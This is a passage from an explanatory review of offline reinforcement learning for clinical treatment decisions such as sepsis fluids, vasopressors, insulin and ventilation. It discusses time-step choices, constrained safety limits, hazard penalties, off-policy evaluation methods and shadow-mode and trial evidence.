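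According to Emory University, where Tang works, the error would lead to overtreatment or undertreatment in nearly half of patient states. One of Tang's own papers was among the 80% of sepsis papers that had made this error. It is easy to miss because the policy looks good when the test data have the same misalignment.

In simulations based on patient data, policies trained on misaligned records did not change mortality. After the researchers paired each summary with the next window's treatment, mortality fell by 8% to 10%. This shows that misalignment can eliminate a policy's benefit. It is weaker evidence that a corrected policy would save lives in a hospital, because a simulator built from records can reproduce their confounding.

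### What regular time steps hide

That correction can still make a glucose reading look like a result of the insulin change it prompted, and Frost and colleagues saw this reversal more often in wider windows. Wide windows also hide emergencies. A dangerously low reading of 40 mg/dL and a high reading of 180 mg/dL average 110, which looks unremarkable. If a doctor changes the insulin several times within a window, the dataset shows only one decision.

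Of the 50 offline studies in their review, 43 had used data resampled into regular steps. To measure the effects of resampling, they ran a simulated trial, first posted in February 2026, of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A trained program stood in for a competent clinician and adjusted insulin at irregular intervals. The researchers then trained behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning policies on its records. They trained each on the original timings and on versions resampled to steps of 10 minutes, 2 hours and 4 hours.

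Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from the original timings. Resampling the records into fixed time windows reduced performance by up to 60%. With four-hour windows, the usual choice in sepsis research, both Q-learning policies and a policy trained only to imitate the simulated clinician did worse than that clinician. This poor performance was not visible in estimates made from the resampled records, which predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved.

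The 10-minute version did better than the wider windows but worse than the original timings. It turned one two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, which gave errors more chances to accumulate. It also trained the policies as if the dose could always be changed often. A high dose chosen on the assumption that it can be corrected in ten minutes can do harm if the next decision comes two hours later.

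Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural timings and including the time between decisions in the model. If τ is the time until the next decision, the critic's target becomes

r + γ^τ Q(s′, π(s′))

With the discount factor γ at 0.99 per hour, a value four hours away is multiplied by 0.96, and one ten minutes away by 0.998. The next state is then the patient's condition when a clinician next made a decision. The simulation probably doesn't capture all the difficulties of doing this in a hospital, because its intervals between decisions were random. Real clinicians return sooner when a patient gets worse, so the timing of decisions also contains information about the patient.

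Sun and Tang compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on real sepsis records in November 2025. They used the same 18,377 intensive-care stays throughout and, to compare the policies fairly, also tested each one on data divided into the other step sizes. These are the results on one-hour data, where the clinicians scored 94.09:

| Step used in training | Estimated survival, % (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
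|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90) | 48 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12 to 97.98) | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03 to 99.39) | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60 to 96.42) | 50 |

The four-hour policy has the highest score but the least data supporting it. Sun and Tang judged the one-hour and two-hour policies the best and most stable overall, though the intervals overlap heavily. On four-hour data, the policies trained with one-, two- and four-hour steps had almost identical scores of 94.87, 94.87 and 94.92.

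The advantage of short steps also depended on how the researchers modelled the clinicians. It appeared when they estimated the clinician policy once, from similar patients, and kept it fixed. When a neural network learned the clinician policy during training, there was no consistent pattern, and 9 of the 16 selected policies had too small an effective sample size, compared with 2 of 16 under the fixed estimate. The comparison also left out stays with less than eight hours of data, which may have excluded some of the patients who deteriorated fastest, for whom short steps could matter most.

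## Which safeguards do not depend on copying clinicians?

A policy that closely follows recorded treatment can repeat clinicians' poor habits and fail to capture the reasons for their good decisions. Developers can instead specify what the policy should avoid, such as low oxygen or sudden dose changes. These rules apply even where clinicians often broke them. Someone still has to define the danger correctly, and most systems with such rules also rely partly on recorded practice.

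### Putting a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, to the usual reward. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a policy feasible if its expected total cost is no higher than a threshold, κ. The goal is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. If the cost is 1 for each hour of dangerously low blood pressure and κ is 0.5, a feasible policy keeps patients' average time in that condition to half an hour or less.

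The common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price on each unit of cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives the standard form:

maximise over policies, and minimise over λ ≥ 0: average reward − λ × (average cost − κ)

For any fixed λ, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so an ordinary actor and critic can do it. Training also adjusts the price, with a step size η:

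λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − κ))

Suppose λ is 20, η is 10, the limit is 0.5 unsafe hours per patient, and the policy averages 0.8. The update raises λ by 10 × (0.8 − 0.5), to 23. If the average later falls to 0.4, λ drops by 1. The weight on a clinician term stays where the designer set it, whereas λ keeps rising for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. With unlimited data, this method finds the best feasible policy.

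With a fixed set of records, the average cost is an estimate and can have the same extrapolation error as a Q-value. If only two patients received a dangerous treatment and both happened to tolerate it, its estimated cost is zero. Cost limits in medicine would often need to be very low, and *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes offline learning under such limits as severely under-studied.

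*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) used MIMIC-III to test a limit on the number of treatments that broke rules drawn from sepsis guidelines, such as by giving high-dose vasopressors before enough fluid. Clinicians broke these rules in 7.9% of decisions. A learned policy broke them in 13.1% without the limit and 5.3% with it, while its estimated value fell only from 0.679 to 0.662, compared with 0.528 for clinicians. The rates of rule-breaking are firmer evidence than the estimated values, which come from fitted Q-evaluation, but they measure compliance with guidelines, not patient outcomes.

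### What an average limit still permits

A limit on expected unsafe hours can permit rare, severe harm. A policy that left 99 patients with no unsafe hours and one patient with 50 would meet the limit of half an hour, because the average is half an hour per patient.

One alternative is a safety limit that applies in every patient state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that each state then needs its own Lagrange multiplier, so a neural network has to approximate them. It also explains that the usual update makes training oscillate, and proposes a more stable way to train the network.

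Even a single multiplier can grow large enough to destabilise training. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark for language models that make clinical decisions, the developers prevented this by capping the multiplier, which sets the penalty for each unit of harm, at 6. A policy can still gain by accepting a unit of harm if doing so earns more than 6 points of reward. According to the paper, the capped method can't guarantee that the limit on safety violations holds.

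### Combining a boundary from records with physiological limits

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, May 2025) puts two kinds of constraint on a sepsis policy, using a method called OGSRL.

The first constraint comes from clinicians' data. A classifier called the guardian learns which combinations of patient state and treatment are common in the records, and every step outside that region adds to a penalty. Inside the region, the policy doesn't have to match what clinicians did. A policy is also penalized if a series of ordinary treatments leads a patient into a condition the records barely contain. The method predicts where a policy would lead patients by learning a model of how they respond to treatment.

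The second constraint comes from medical knowledge. Oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92%, and urine output at or above 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour.

The main theorem concerns a developer who finds a policy in the learned model under slightly stricter limits, with a margin large enough to cover the estimation errors. With probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, the policy then meets the original limits in reality, and its expected reward falls short of the best feasible policy's by at most

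εᵣ + 2εₖ + 2ε_H

β is the permitted chance of leaving the guardian's region within H steps, and δ is the chance that the data are misleading. The three errors come from imperfect optimisation (εᵣ), the learned patient model (εₖ) and events after step H (ε_H). "Meeting the limits" means keeping the expected cost within them, so individual patients' oxygen could still fall below 92%.

The proof assumes that the recorded state is complete, that probabilities change smoothly from one patient state to the next, and that the data have at least a minimum density everywhere inside the true region. Yan and colleagues call the last assumption strong in general. Their software uses simpler approximations of the guardian and patient model in the proof.

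The theorem gives no useful guarantee with realistic amounts of data. With γ at 0.99 and H at 20 steps, the length of the study's patient histories, ε_H is about 8,200 times the largest cost of a single step, while the total discounted cost is at most 100 times that cost. Much of this comes from the infinite horizon, as with Schulman and colleagues' allowance, but εₖ would remain even if treatment stopped at step 20. With 13 patient features and two doses, one term in εₖ is √[log(1/δ) / (N × h²⁸)], where N is the number of records and h is the width of a smoothing window. At h = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 80 billion records. The study has fewer than 400,000, from 18,923 intensive-care stays.

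The experiments are more informative about what each constraint does:

| | Agreement with clinicians | Average change in vasopressor dose between steps | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | – | 4.34 | 6.32% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 78.9% | 4.18 | 4.86% |
| Physiological limits only | about 0% | 50.5 | not available |
| Guardian only | 57.1% | 1.24 | 2.32% |
| Both | 54.9% | 4.34 | 1.38% |

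With only the physiological limits in place, the policy changed vasopressor doses more than 11 times as much as clinicians did. A model learned from records has no similar cases to use in predicting the effects of such doses, so it may fail to predict harm. The boundary drawn from clinicians' data kept the doses plausible, so this safeguard is only partly independent of clinical practice.

The best-known result, a 78% reduction in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38%, is a model estimate. Yan and colleagues simulated patients by looking up similar cases in the records and counted how many died. The policy had trained in a simulator of the same kind, so it could have exploited errors that the two simulators shared.

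### Sudden changes in vasopressor dose

Other researchers start from a specific clinical hazard and count how often a policy would cause it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) looked for single-step jumps between no vasopressor and the highest dose level. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so stopping a high dose abruptly can make blood pressure collapse. Starting a high dose abruptly can raise blood pressure dangerously or disturb the heart's rhythm.

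They first trained a standard Q-learning policy. They then added the change in dose since the previous step to the patient state, and penalised recommendations that differed from the previous dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| | Patients with a jump, of 2,160 | Steps with a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original policy | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
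| Modified policy | 170 (7.9%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The original policy had the highest estimated value, but the jumps could not be detected from that value. The modification removed more than three-quarters of the jumps, though the modified policy still made three times as many as clinicians did. It also lost about three-quarters of the original policy's estimated advantage over clinicians.

The rule also has a gap. Moving between the lowest non-zero dose level (median 0.04) and the highest (median 0.786) is a change of 0.746, just under the threshold, so a policy could make this almost identical jump without any penalty.

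### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) covered both overdosing and underdosing. They tested the AI Clinician, the sepsis system that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Expert clinicians helped them define four hazards using mean blood pressure and central venous pressure (CVP, the pressure in the large veins near the heart), both in mm Hg.

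| Hazard | Decisions where it could occur | Clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour, with blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Highest vasopressor dose, with blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, with blood pressure at most 55 and CVP at most 5 | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Highest fluid dose, with blood pressure at least 75, CVP at least 15 and over 10 litres already accumulated | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

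Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Some decisions met more than one definition of a hazard. The AI Clinician did better on three of the hazards. The difference for withholding fluid was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician's recorded decision met one of the definitions. This is almost the reverse of a clinician term, because a clinician's action can now count against a treatment. The retrained version recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than clinicians made and 6% fewer than the original. Its estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for clinicians. The new penalties count towards that score, so the lower value doesn't show that patients would do worse.

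Nearly 19,000 hazardous recommendations is still a lot for a system trained to avoid them. A high enough score from the critic can outweigh the penalty for a hazardous recommendation, just as it can outweigh a term that favors clinicians' actions. The AI Clinician also sorts patients into 750 groups and gives each group one recommendation. If a group mixes patients with low and normal blood pressure, no single recommendation can suit all of them.

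The researchers did not measure what happened to patients after hazardous decisions. Their results are useful evidence that the retrained policy follows the experts' rules more often, but they do not show that it would prevent deaths.

### Limiting lactate in simulated patients

Two studies from June 2026, by largely the same team, put a limit on blood lactate during sepsis treatment. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, required the whole course of treatment to stay below the limit with high probability:

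probability that lactate is within the limit at every moment ≥ 1 − α

This is stricter than limiting an average, because one long violation counts as a failure for that patient. Lactate can also rise between checks, so the method requires a safety margin at each one. If the limit is 8.5 mmol/L and lactate could rise by 1.5 before the next check, the current reading must be at or below 7.0.

They built a simulator of one representative patient from MIMIC-III data and let each policy make up to eight treatment decisions. Some policies chose when to make the next decision, and others had to decide at equal intervals. The table gives the percentage of 500 simulated courses that counted as safe, judged from a critical time 20 hours into treatment:

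| Training method | Policy chose the timing | Equal intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 100% | 0.6% |
| The same with a projection step | 99.6% | 4.6% |
| Soft actor-critic, no lactate limit | 25.8% | 0% |
| Trust region policy optimisation, no lactate limit | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The near-perfect results required both the lactate limit and flexible timing. The limit achieved almost nothing at equal intervals, and flexible timing achieved little without the limit. These results come from one simulated patient, on whom the policies could be trained by unrestricted trial and error.

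The threshold is also questionable, because average lactate was 6.23 under the policy with the perfect safety score. The researchers note that doctors consider lactate above 2 abnormal and that patients above 4 are significantly more likely to die.

The second study, *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), used a lactate limit of 4 and tested policies on simulators of 70 patients. A single policy for everyone, trained with a Lagrange multiplier and equal intervals, kept lactate below the limit for 89.2% of the time on average. The figure was 91.5% for policies trained for clusters of similar patients and 97.5% for policies trained on each patient's own simulator, but no hospital would have such a simulator for a new patient.

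Results varied widely between patients around the 89.2% average. The standard deviation was 29.5 percentage points, close to the maximum of about 31 for that average. A spread this large requires most patients to have been below the limit almost all the time and roughly one in ten to have been above it almost all the time.

Letting the cluster policies choose their own timing improved the average organ-failure score from 7.23 to 7.16 but reduced the share of time below the lactate limit from 91.5% to 88.4%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients. Still, a developer who looked only at organ failure would have missed the change in lactate.

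### Offering several treatments

A system can also recommend several treatments and let a person choose among them. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes* (2012) describes policies that recommend every treatment that is not inferior on any of several competing outcomes. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for a single outcome, survival. Its policy returns a set of treatments with nearly the same Q-value, and the clinician or patient chooses among them based on factors the reward does not include, such as side effects.

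A treatment *a* belongs to the set if

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V*(s)

V*(s) is the value of the best possible policy in state s, and ζ is the permitted loss as a fraction of that value. If the best value is 90 and ζ is 0.05, treatments scoring at least 85.5 qualify, so the permitted loss is 4.5 points. For a sicker patient with a best value of 40, the cut-off is 38 and the permitted loss is only 2 points.

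This Q-value is calculated on the assumption that somebody will choose the worst treatment in every later set. Without that assumption, small losses could accumulate. A 5% loss at each of 18 decisions would leave 40% of the original value. Tang and colleagues prove that their method stays within the permitted loss if rewards are never negative and a patient can never return to an earlier state. The proof doesn't cover the sepsis test, because sepsis patients can return to earlier states and the reward for death was −100.

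On MIMIC-III, a ζ of 0.05 gave more than one option in half of the patient states. The system considered only treatments that clinicians had given at least five times in a state, a counting rule like SPIBB's. It often rated similar volumes of fluid as nearly equivalent, which Tang and colleagues think makes sense for some patient states but not all. It also rated very high doses of both fluids and vasopressors as nearly equivalent to giving neither. Tang and colleagues suggest that some patients were so ill that either choice led to a similar outcome. Confounding could produce the same pattern, if doctors withheld treatment both from patients who didn't need it and from those who were dying. Under either explanation, a doctor should not treat very high doses and no treatment as interchangeable.

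### Filtering out large changes

*Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that filters its recommendations after training. It advises on two ventilator settings for patients with severe COVID-19: the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. The filter, called "king-knight" after the chess pieces, lets each setting change by at most one level at a time and lets the system advise stopping ventilation only at certain settings.

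Unlike a penalty in training, the filter prevents the system from recommending a distant setting, however extreme the critic's score for it. The filter doesn't require a prediction of what clinicians would do next, although it starts from the setting they chose last.

The filter can't detect a series of small steps in the wrong direction, and it can block a change that a patient needs. If a patient's oxygen levels suddenly collapse, raising the delivered oxygen from 40–60% to 80–100% would take two hourly recommendations. Roggeveen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter rules out potentially better but riskier actions, and that a doctor's choice can then be better than the system's.

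### Who sets the limits, and who may break them

Clinicians still influence all these rules, but through their stated judgement instead of their recorded actions. Stated judgement is easier to inspect and dispute, though it still varies, as the lactate limits of 8.5 and 4 show. Festor and colleagues found no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated their comparisons over a range of values. They also describe CVP as a poor measure of whether a patient needs fluid, which they used because the data held nothing better. The rules don't cover hazards that can't be identified from the records or that nobody thought of.

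A rule that suits most patients can also be wrong for a particular patient. After bleeding around the brain, arteries may go into spasm, and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure and maintain blood flow. Festor and colleagues would class the highest dose as a hazard when blood pressure is above 95. They say clinicians probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions knowingly, for reasons like this.

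Their most common hazard, leaving low blood pressure untreated, raises the same doubt. Clinicians did this more often when patients had less organ failure and lower lactate, so they may have been tolerating low readings in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The retrained system recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, perhaps for these patients. Some of them may have needed the drug, but others would have received it only because of the rule.

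Developers can write known exceptions into a rule if the records contain the diagnosis. For other exceptions, doctors must be able to overrule the system, and how well they do that in practice needs separate testing. If a rule blocks the system's first choice for the patient with the brain haemorrhage, showing no recommendation would be safer than showing the next-best dose, because the rule and the critic may both fail to account for the haemorrhage.

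## How can such a policy be tested before it advises on patients?

Most published evidence for treatment policies comes from old records, and much of it can't show that patients would benefit. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result can show |
|---|---|
| Agreement with recorded treatment | The policy resembles past practice |
| Mortality read from the policy's own Q-values | The critic gives the policy high scores |
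| Better outcomes where doctors happened to match the policy | An association that deserves a proper test |
| Off-policy evaluation | Patients might do better, if the records are complete and cover the policy's choices |
| Shadow mode, with the advice hidden | The software works on live data and its advice looks reasonable |
| Small trial without a control group | Doctors can use the system, and it caused no very common severe harm |
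| Randomised trial | Patients in those hospitals did better, or no worse, with the system than without it |

Developers can also count hazardous recommendations at any of these stages, as Festor and colleagues did for the AI Clinician.

### Agreement and estimated mortality

A clinician term trains a policy to agree with doctors, so high agreement mainly confirms that the training worked. Very low agreement is a useful warning of a fault. But a policy can improve care only where it departs from what doctors do, and an agreement rate doesn't show whether those departures are good. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* reports how much probability its policy gives to the clinician's action and interprets a low figure as a sign that the action was poor by the policy's standards, but a low figure could just as well mean that the policy is wrong.

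"Estimated mortality", the measure behind the best-known claim for SRL-RNN, seems to be about patients but depends on Q-values. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* shows how researchers connect the two:

1. Train a critic on the treatments clinicians gave, using the recorded next treatment in the target.
2. Use this critic to estimate each patient's expected return.
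3. Sort the patients into 20 groups by expected return and calculate the survival rate in each group.

A developer can then look up a new policy's average Q-value on the resulting curve. Suppose 12% of patients with a Q-value near 80 died, and 5% of those with a Q-value near 90. If clinicians average 80 and the new policy averages 90, the curve gives an estimated fall in mortality from 12% to 5%.

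The patients who scored 90 had a mortality of 5% under their own doctors' care, but they were probably less ill to begin with. The curve shows that the scores separate mild from severe illness, not that a sicker patient would get the same chance of survival if a different treatment raised the score to 90.

The policy's figure of 90 may also be wrong, because the actor was trained to find treatments that its critic scores highly. Across about 450 training runs on the Korean stroke registry, Rhee found that values read directly from the policies' own Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as those from a separate evaluation.

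### When doctors happened to agree with the policy

Researchers also compare outcomes for patients whose treatment was close to a policy's recommendations with outcomes for patients whose treatment was not. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Blood sugar control was typically good when the doctor's dose was close to the system's, and it got worse as the difference between the doses grew.

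VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, is a more recent case. It uses offline reinforcement learning and incorporates intensive-care doctors' preferences. Its developers published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, and Azra Bihorac, who leads a group working on similar methods, discusses the results in Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). The study included 4,296 adults:

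| Group | Patients | Extra ventilator-free days when care was closer to VentPilot's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 3,002 | – |
| Internal validation, Seoul National University Hospital | 283 | 5.0 |
| External validation, Mayo Clinic | 1,011 | 3.1 |

These differences are large, and it is encouraging that the association also appeared in a hospital on another continent. But nobody had assigned patients to treatment guided by VentPilot, and Bihorac points out that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who were easier to manage.

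An example shows how large that effect can be. Suppose 100 mildly ill patients have 25 ventilator-free days each and 100 severely ill patients have 5 each, whatever settings their doctors choose. Doctors happen to match the system for 60 of the mild patients and 40 of the severe ones. The matched patients then average 17 ventilator-free days and the others 13, so the system appears to add four days even though it made no difference. VentPilot's developers weighted the patients to correct for differences like this, but weighting can correct only for differences that were recorded. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in sepsis for a policy that gave no treatment.

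VentPilot also did better than clinicians in a fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a policy's value in units of the study's reward. That result is separate from the extra days. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for further clinical evaluation.

### Reweighting the patients in the records

Off-policy evaluation tries to answer the question more directly, and there are several ways to do it.

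Importance sampling uses the real outcomes of real patients but changes how much each patient counts. A patient's weight is a product over all the treatment decisions:

w = [π(a₀|s₀) / μ(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × …

Here π is the new policy's probability of giving the treatment the patient received, and μ is the clinicians' probability. If the policy would give a treatment 80% of the time and clinicians gave it 40% of the time, receiving that treatment doubles a patient's weight. The estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased.

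A few patients can dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Three patients with weights of 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of 100/66, or about 1.5.

The problem is worst for a policy that always recommends one treatment in each state. If a doctor gave a different treatment even once, the ratio for that decision is zero, and so is the patient's weight. The table shows how many of 2,000 patients would still have a nonzero weight after 18 decisions, if the doctor's treatment had the same chance of matching the policy's at every decision.

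| Chance that the doctor gave the policy's treatment | Patients who still count |
|---|---|
| 95% | 794 |
| 90% | 300 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 60% | 0.2 |

With 36 patients and a mortality of about 6%, the estimate would depend on roughly two deaths, and one more would raise it by almost three percentage points. Several of the sepsis policies described earlier agreed with clinicians in only 55% to 69% of decisions. In practice, matches tend to cluster in patients with simple courses, so more patients would remain than the table shows, but the policy would hardly change treatment for most of them.

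In Rhee's study the effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94. Rhee considered this far too low and ruled out importance sampling.

Even a policy that imitates clinicians can have this problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, a policy fitted to clinicians' actions had an effective sample size of 2.46 out of 500 test patients. One reason is that researchers have to estimate how likely clinicians were to choose each action, and small errors multiply across decisions. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of 18 decisions, the patient's weight is 6.7 times too large.

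*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) limits extreme weights by mixing a 5% share of random choice into its model of clinicians. With 25 treatments, this would keep every estimated probability at or above 0.2%, so no single ratio could exceed 500. This makes the weights more stable but adds the assumption that doctors sometimes choose at random.

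Apart from any safety it provides, a clinician term therefore makes a policy easier to evaluate from records, because it keeps the policy closer to practice. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* recommends reporting the effective sample size with every value estimate and having a policy give no advice where the records don't support it. The review draws both recommendations from research on other problems and notes that nobody has tested them in heart-support care.

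### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids multiplying ratios and uses every patient's record. It trains a new critic for the finished policy by repeating one regression:

Qₖ₊₁ = the function of s and a that best fits r + γQₖ(s′, π(s′)) across the records

Fitted Q-evaluation keeps the policy fixed, so its training doesn't search for treatments with inflated scores. Overestimation is therefore less likely than in the critic that trained the actor. But the target still includes a score for π(s′), the policy's next treatment, so extrapolation error remains possible. In the earlier example, where both patients given a high vasopressor dose survived, fitted Q-evaluation would also score the dose at 100.

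Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's scores and corrects them with real outcomes. For a single decision, it is

estimate = the average of Q̂(s, π(s)) + w × [r − Q̂(s, a)]

Q̂ is the model's estimate, and the bracket is its error for the treatment the patient received. Suppose a policy always gives a treatment that the model scores at 90. Of 400 similar patients, 100 received it and 80 of those survived. Each of the 100 has a weight of 4, because clinicians gave the treatment a quarter of the time. The model's average error for them is −10, so the correction is 100 × 4 × (−10) / 400 = −10, which lowers the estimate from 90 to the correct 80.

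If the clinicians' probabilities were wrong but the model was right, the model's errors would average out to zero and the correction would add no bias. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two has to be right.

The method doesn't solve the problem of rare treatments. If only two of the 400 patients had received the treatment and both had survived, each would have a weight of 200. The correction would be 2 × 200 × 10 / 400 = +10, so two patients would raise the estimate to 100. Over many decisions, the method still has to multiply ratios.

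A fourth approach, which Yan and colleagues used, runs the policy in a simulator built from the records.

### How much to trust an estimate from records

Researchers can reach different conclusions about a policy from the same data. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Results varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers defined the decision problem. In some settings, random baselines did better than the learned policies. A favourable estimate from a single set-up is therefore weak evidence, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

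Using several methods helps expose errors, but a reason for treatment that is missing from the records can bias all four in the same way. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises treating agreement between methods as a diagnostic, because they share assumptions. In the language-model sepsis study, the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates both favoured the new policy. Their agreement is reassuring about the calculations, but both estimates used the same recorded states and outcomes.

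Choosing the policy with the highest estimated survival rate creates a further bias. Suppose eight policies all have a true survival rate of 94%, and each estimate has a typical random error of 1.5 points. The highest of the eight estimates will average about 96%. A fair test needs patients whose data the developer did not use to train the policies or choose among them. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, warn that the lack of a standard procedure has led to practices that risk overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations.

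These methods are more useful for rejecting a policy than for approving one. If hardly any records support its choices, or if it does no better than giving no treatment, there is little reason to test it on patients.

### Six steps towards the bedside

Zhao arranges the evidence for a healthcare policy as a ladder with six steps:

1. **Formulation.** Do the states, treatments and reward describe the real clinical decision?
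2. **Identification.** Can the records support the comparison, given their gaps and hidden reasons for treatment?
3. **Estimation.** Does off-policy evaluation suggest a benefit over clinicians and simple alternatives?
4. **Stress testing.** Does the benefit survive changes in the reward, the patients, the hospital or the assumptions about missing information?
5. **Prospective study.** Does the system help when people use it in their normal work?
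6. **Monitoring.** Does it keep helping as patients and practice change?

Most acute-care studies in Zhao's review compare policies on records from one or two intensive-care databases, so they reach the third step at most. Zhao calls this work an early result and objects only when researchers present a high estimate as a clinical improvement.

The later steps do not replace the earlier ones. A randomised trial of a sedation policy could show less pain and still miss extra deaths if its designers chose the wrong outcome at the first step. If a small change in the reward's weights at the fourth step leads to a very different policy, the developer has found a problem with the reward rather than the best treatment.

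Zhao recommends testing on data from other hospitals and later years, because a random split of one dataset hides differences between hospitals and between years. Zhao also proposes requiring more evidence for systems whose actions are more immediate and harder to reverse. This framework comes from a narrative review, and Zhao offers no data on whether systems that follow it are safer.

### Comparing advice in shadow mode

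In shadow mode, a system makes recommendations that do not affect treatment, and researchers compare them with doctors' decisions. Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal tested an actor-critic policy this way in *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020), after training it to stay near clinicians' recorded decisions. They showed three intensive-care consultants the histories of ten patients from MIMIC-III. The consultants recommended doses of fluids and vasopressors and gave a range of uncertainty for each.

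Each consultant's range of acceptable doses makes it possible to tell whether a dose merely differs from the consultant's first choice or is one the consultant would consider unreasonable. One score was the share of consultants whose range included a given dose. The researchers also counted doses outside all three ranges.

| | Doctors in the records | AI Clinician | New actor-critic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
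| Fluids: share of consultants whose range included the dose | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| Fluids: doses outside every range | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Vasopressors: share of consultants whose range included the dose | 70% | 47% | 64% |
| Vasopressors: doses outside every range | 3% | 23% | 3% |

Almost a quarter of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses were outside every consultant's range. The new policy did much better, but the study was a small pilot. The percentages are consistent with a total of about 30 decisions, so 3% is probably a single dose.

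The doctors' recorded fluid doses fell outside every range more often than the new policy's did. Li and colleagues suggest these doses may reflect events missing from the data. A policy trained to stay near average practice may also produce middling doses that few consultants would reject, whether or not they are the best.

A live test is more demanding. In *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026) describe a study intended to include 530 patients on ventilators at several European hospitals. The system was trained with conservative Q-learning on 10,057 stays from three public databases. It reads each patient's data in real time and stores its recommendations where the treating doctors can't see them. Because it runs live, it can't use measurements that haven't arrived yet, which is an easy mistake to make when testing on old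 records.

The main result will be the share of time that doctors' settings fall within the recommended ranges. A system that usually recommended no change could score well, as with the ventilation policy of Yu, Ren and Dong.

Theilen and colleagues will also record whether the system and the doctors change settings in the same direction, and the time between the system's proposed change and the doctor's own. These measures focus on the moments when someone makes a decision. If the system proposed lowering the oxygen two hours before the doctors did, independent experts could review whether the earlier change would have been safe.

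The study will follow patients for 180 days, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't show that the advice would improve outcomes. Doctors control the ventilator throughout, so the study never tests the system on the conditions its own advice would create.

### Trials with patients

The best trial evidence for a policy trained partly on clinicians' actions comes from insulin dosing. RL-DITR, a dosing policy, learned from the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. It was trained both to copy doctors' doses and to choose doses that led to good results in a learned model of the patient.

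Before treating anyone, its developers compared it with 15 physicians on 226 insulin decisions from 40 patients' records. They measured the average difference from doses chosen by an expert panel:

| | Average difference from the panel (units of insulin) |
|---|---|
| Junior physicians | 1.46 |
| Intermediate physicians | 1.27 |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 |
| Senior physicians | 0.95 |

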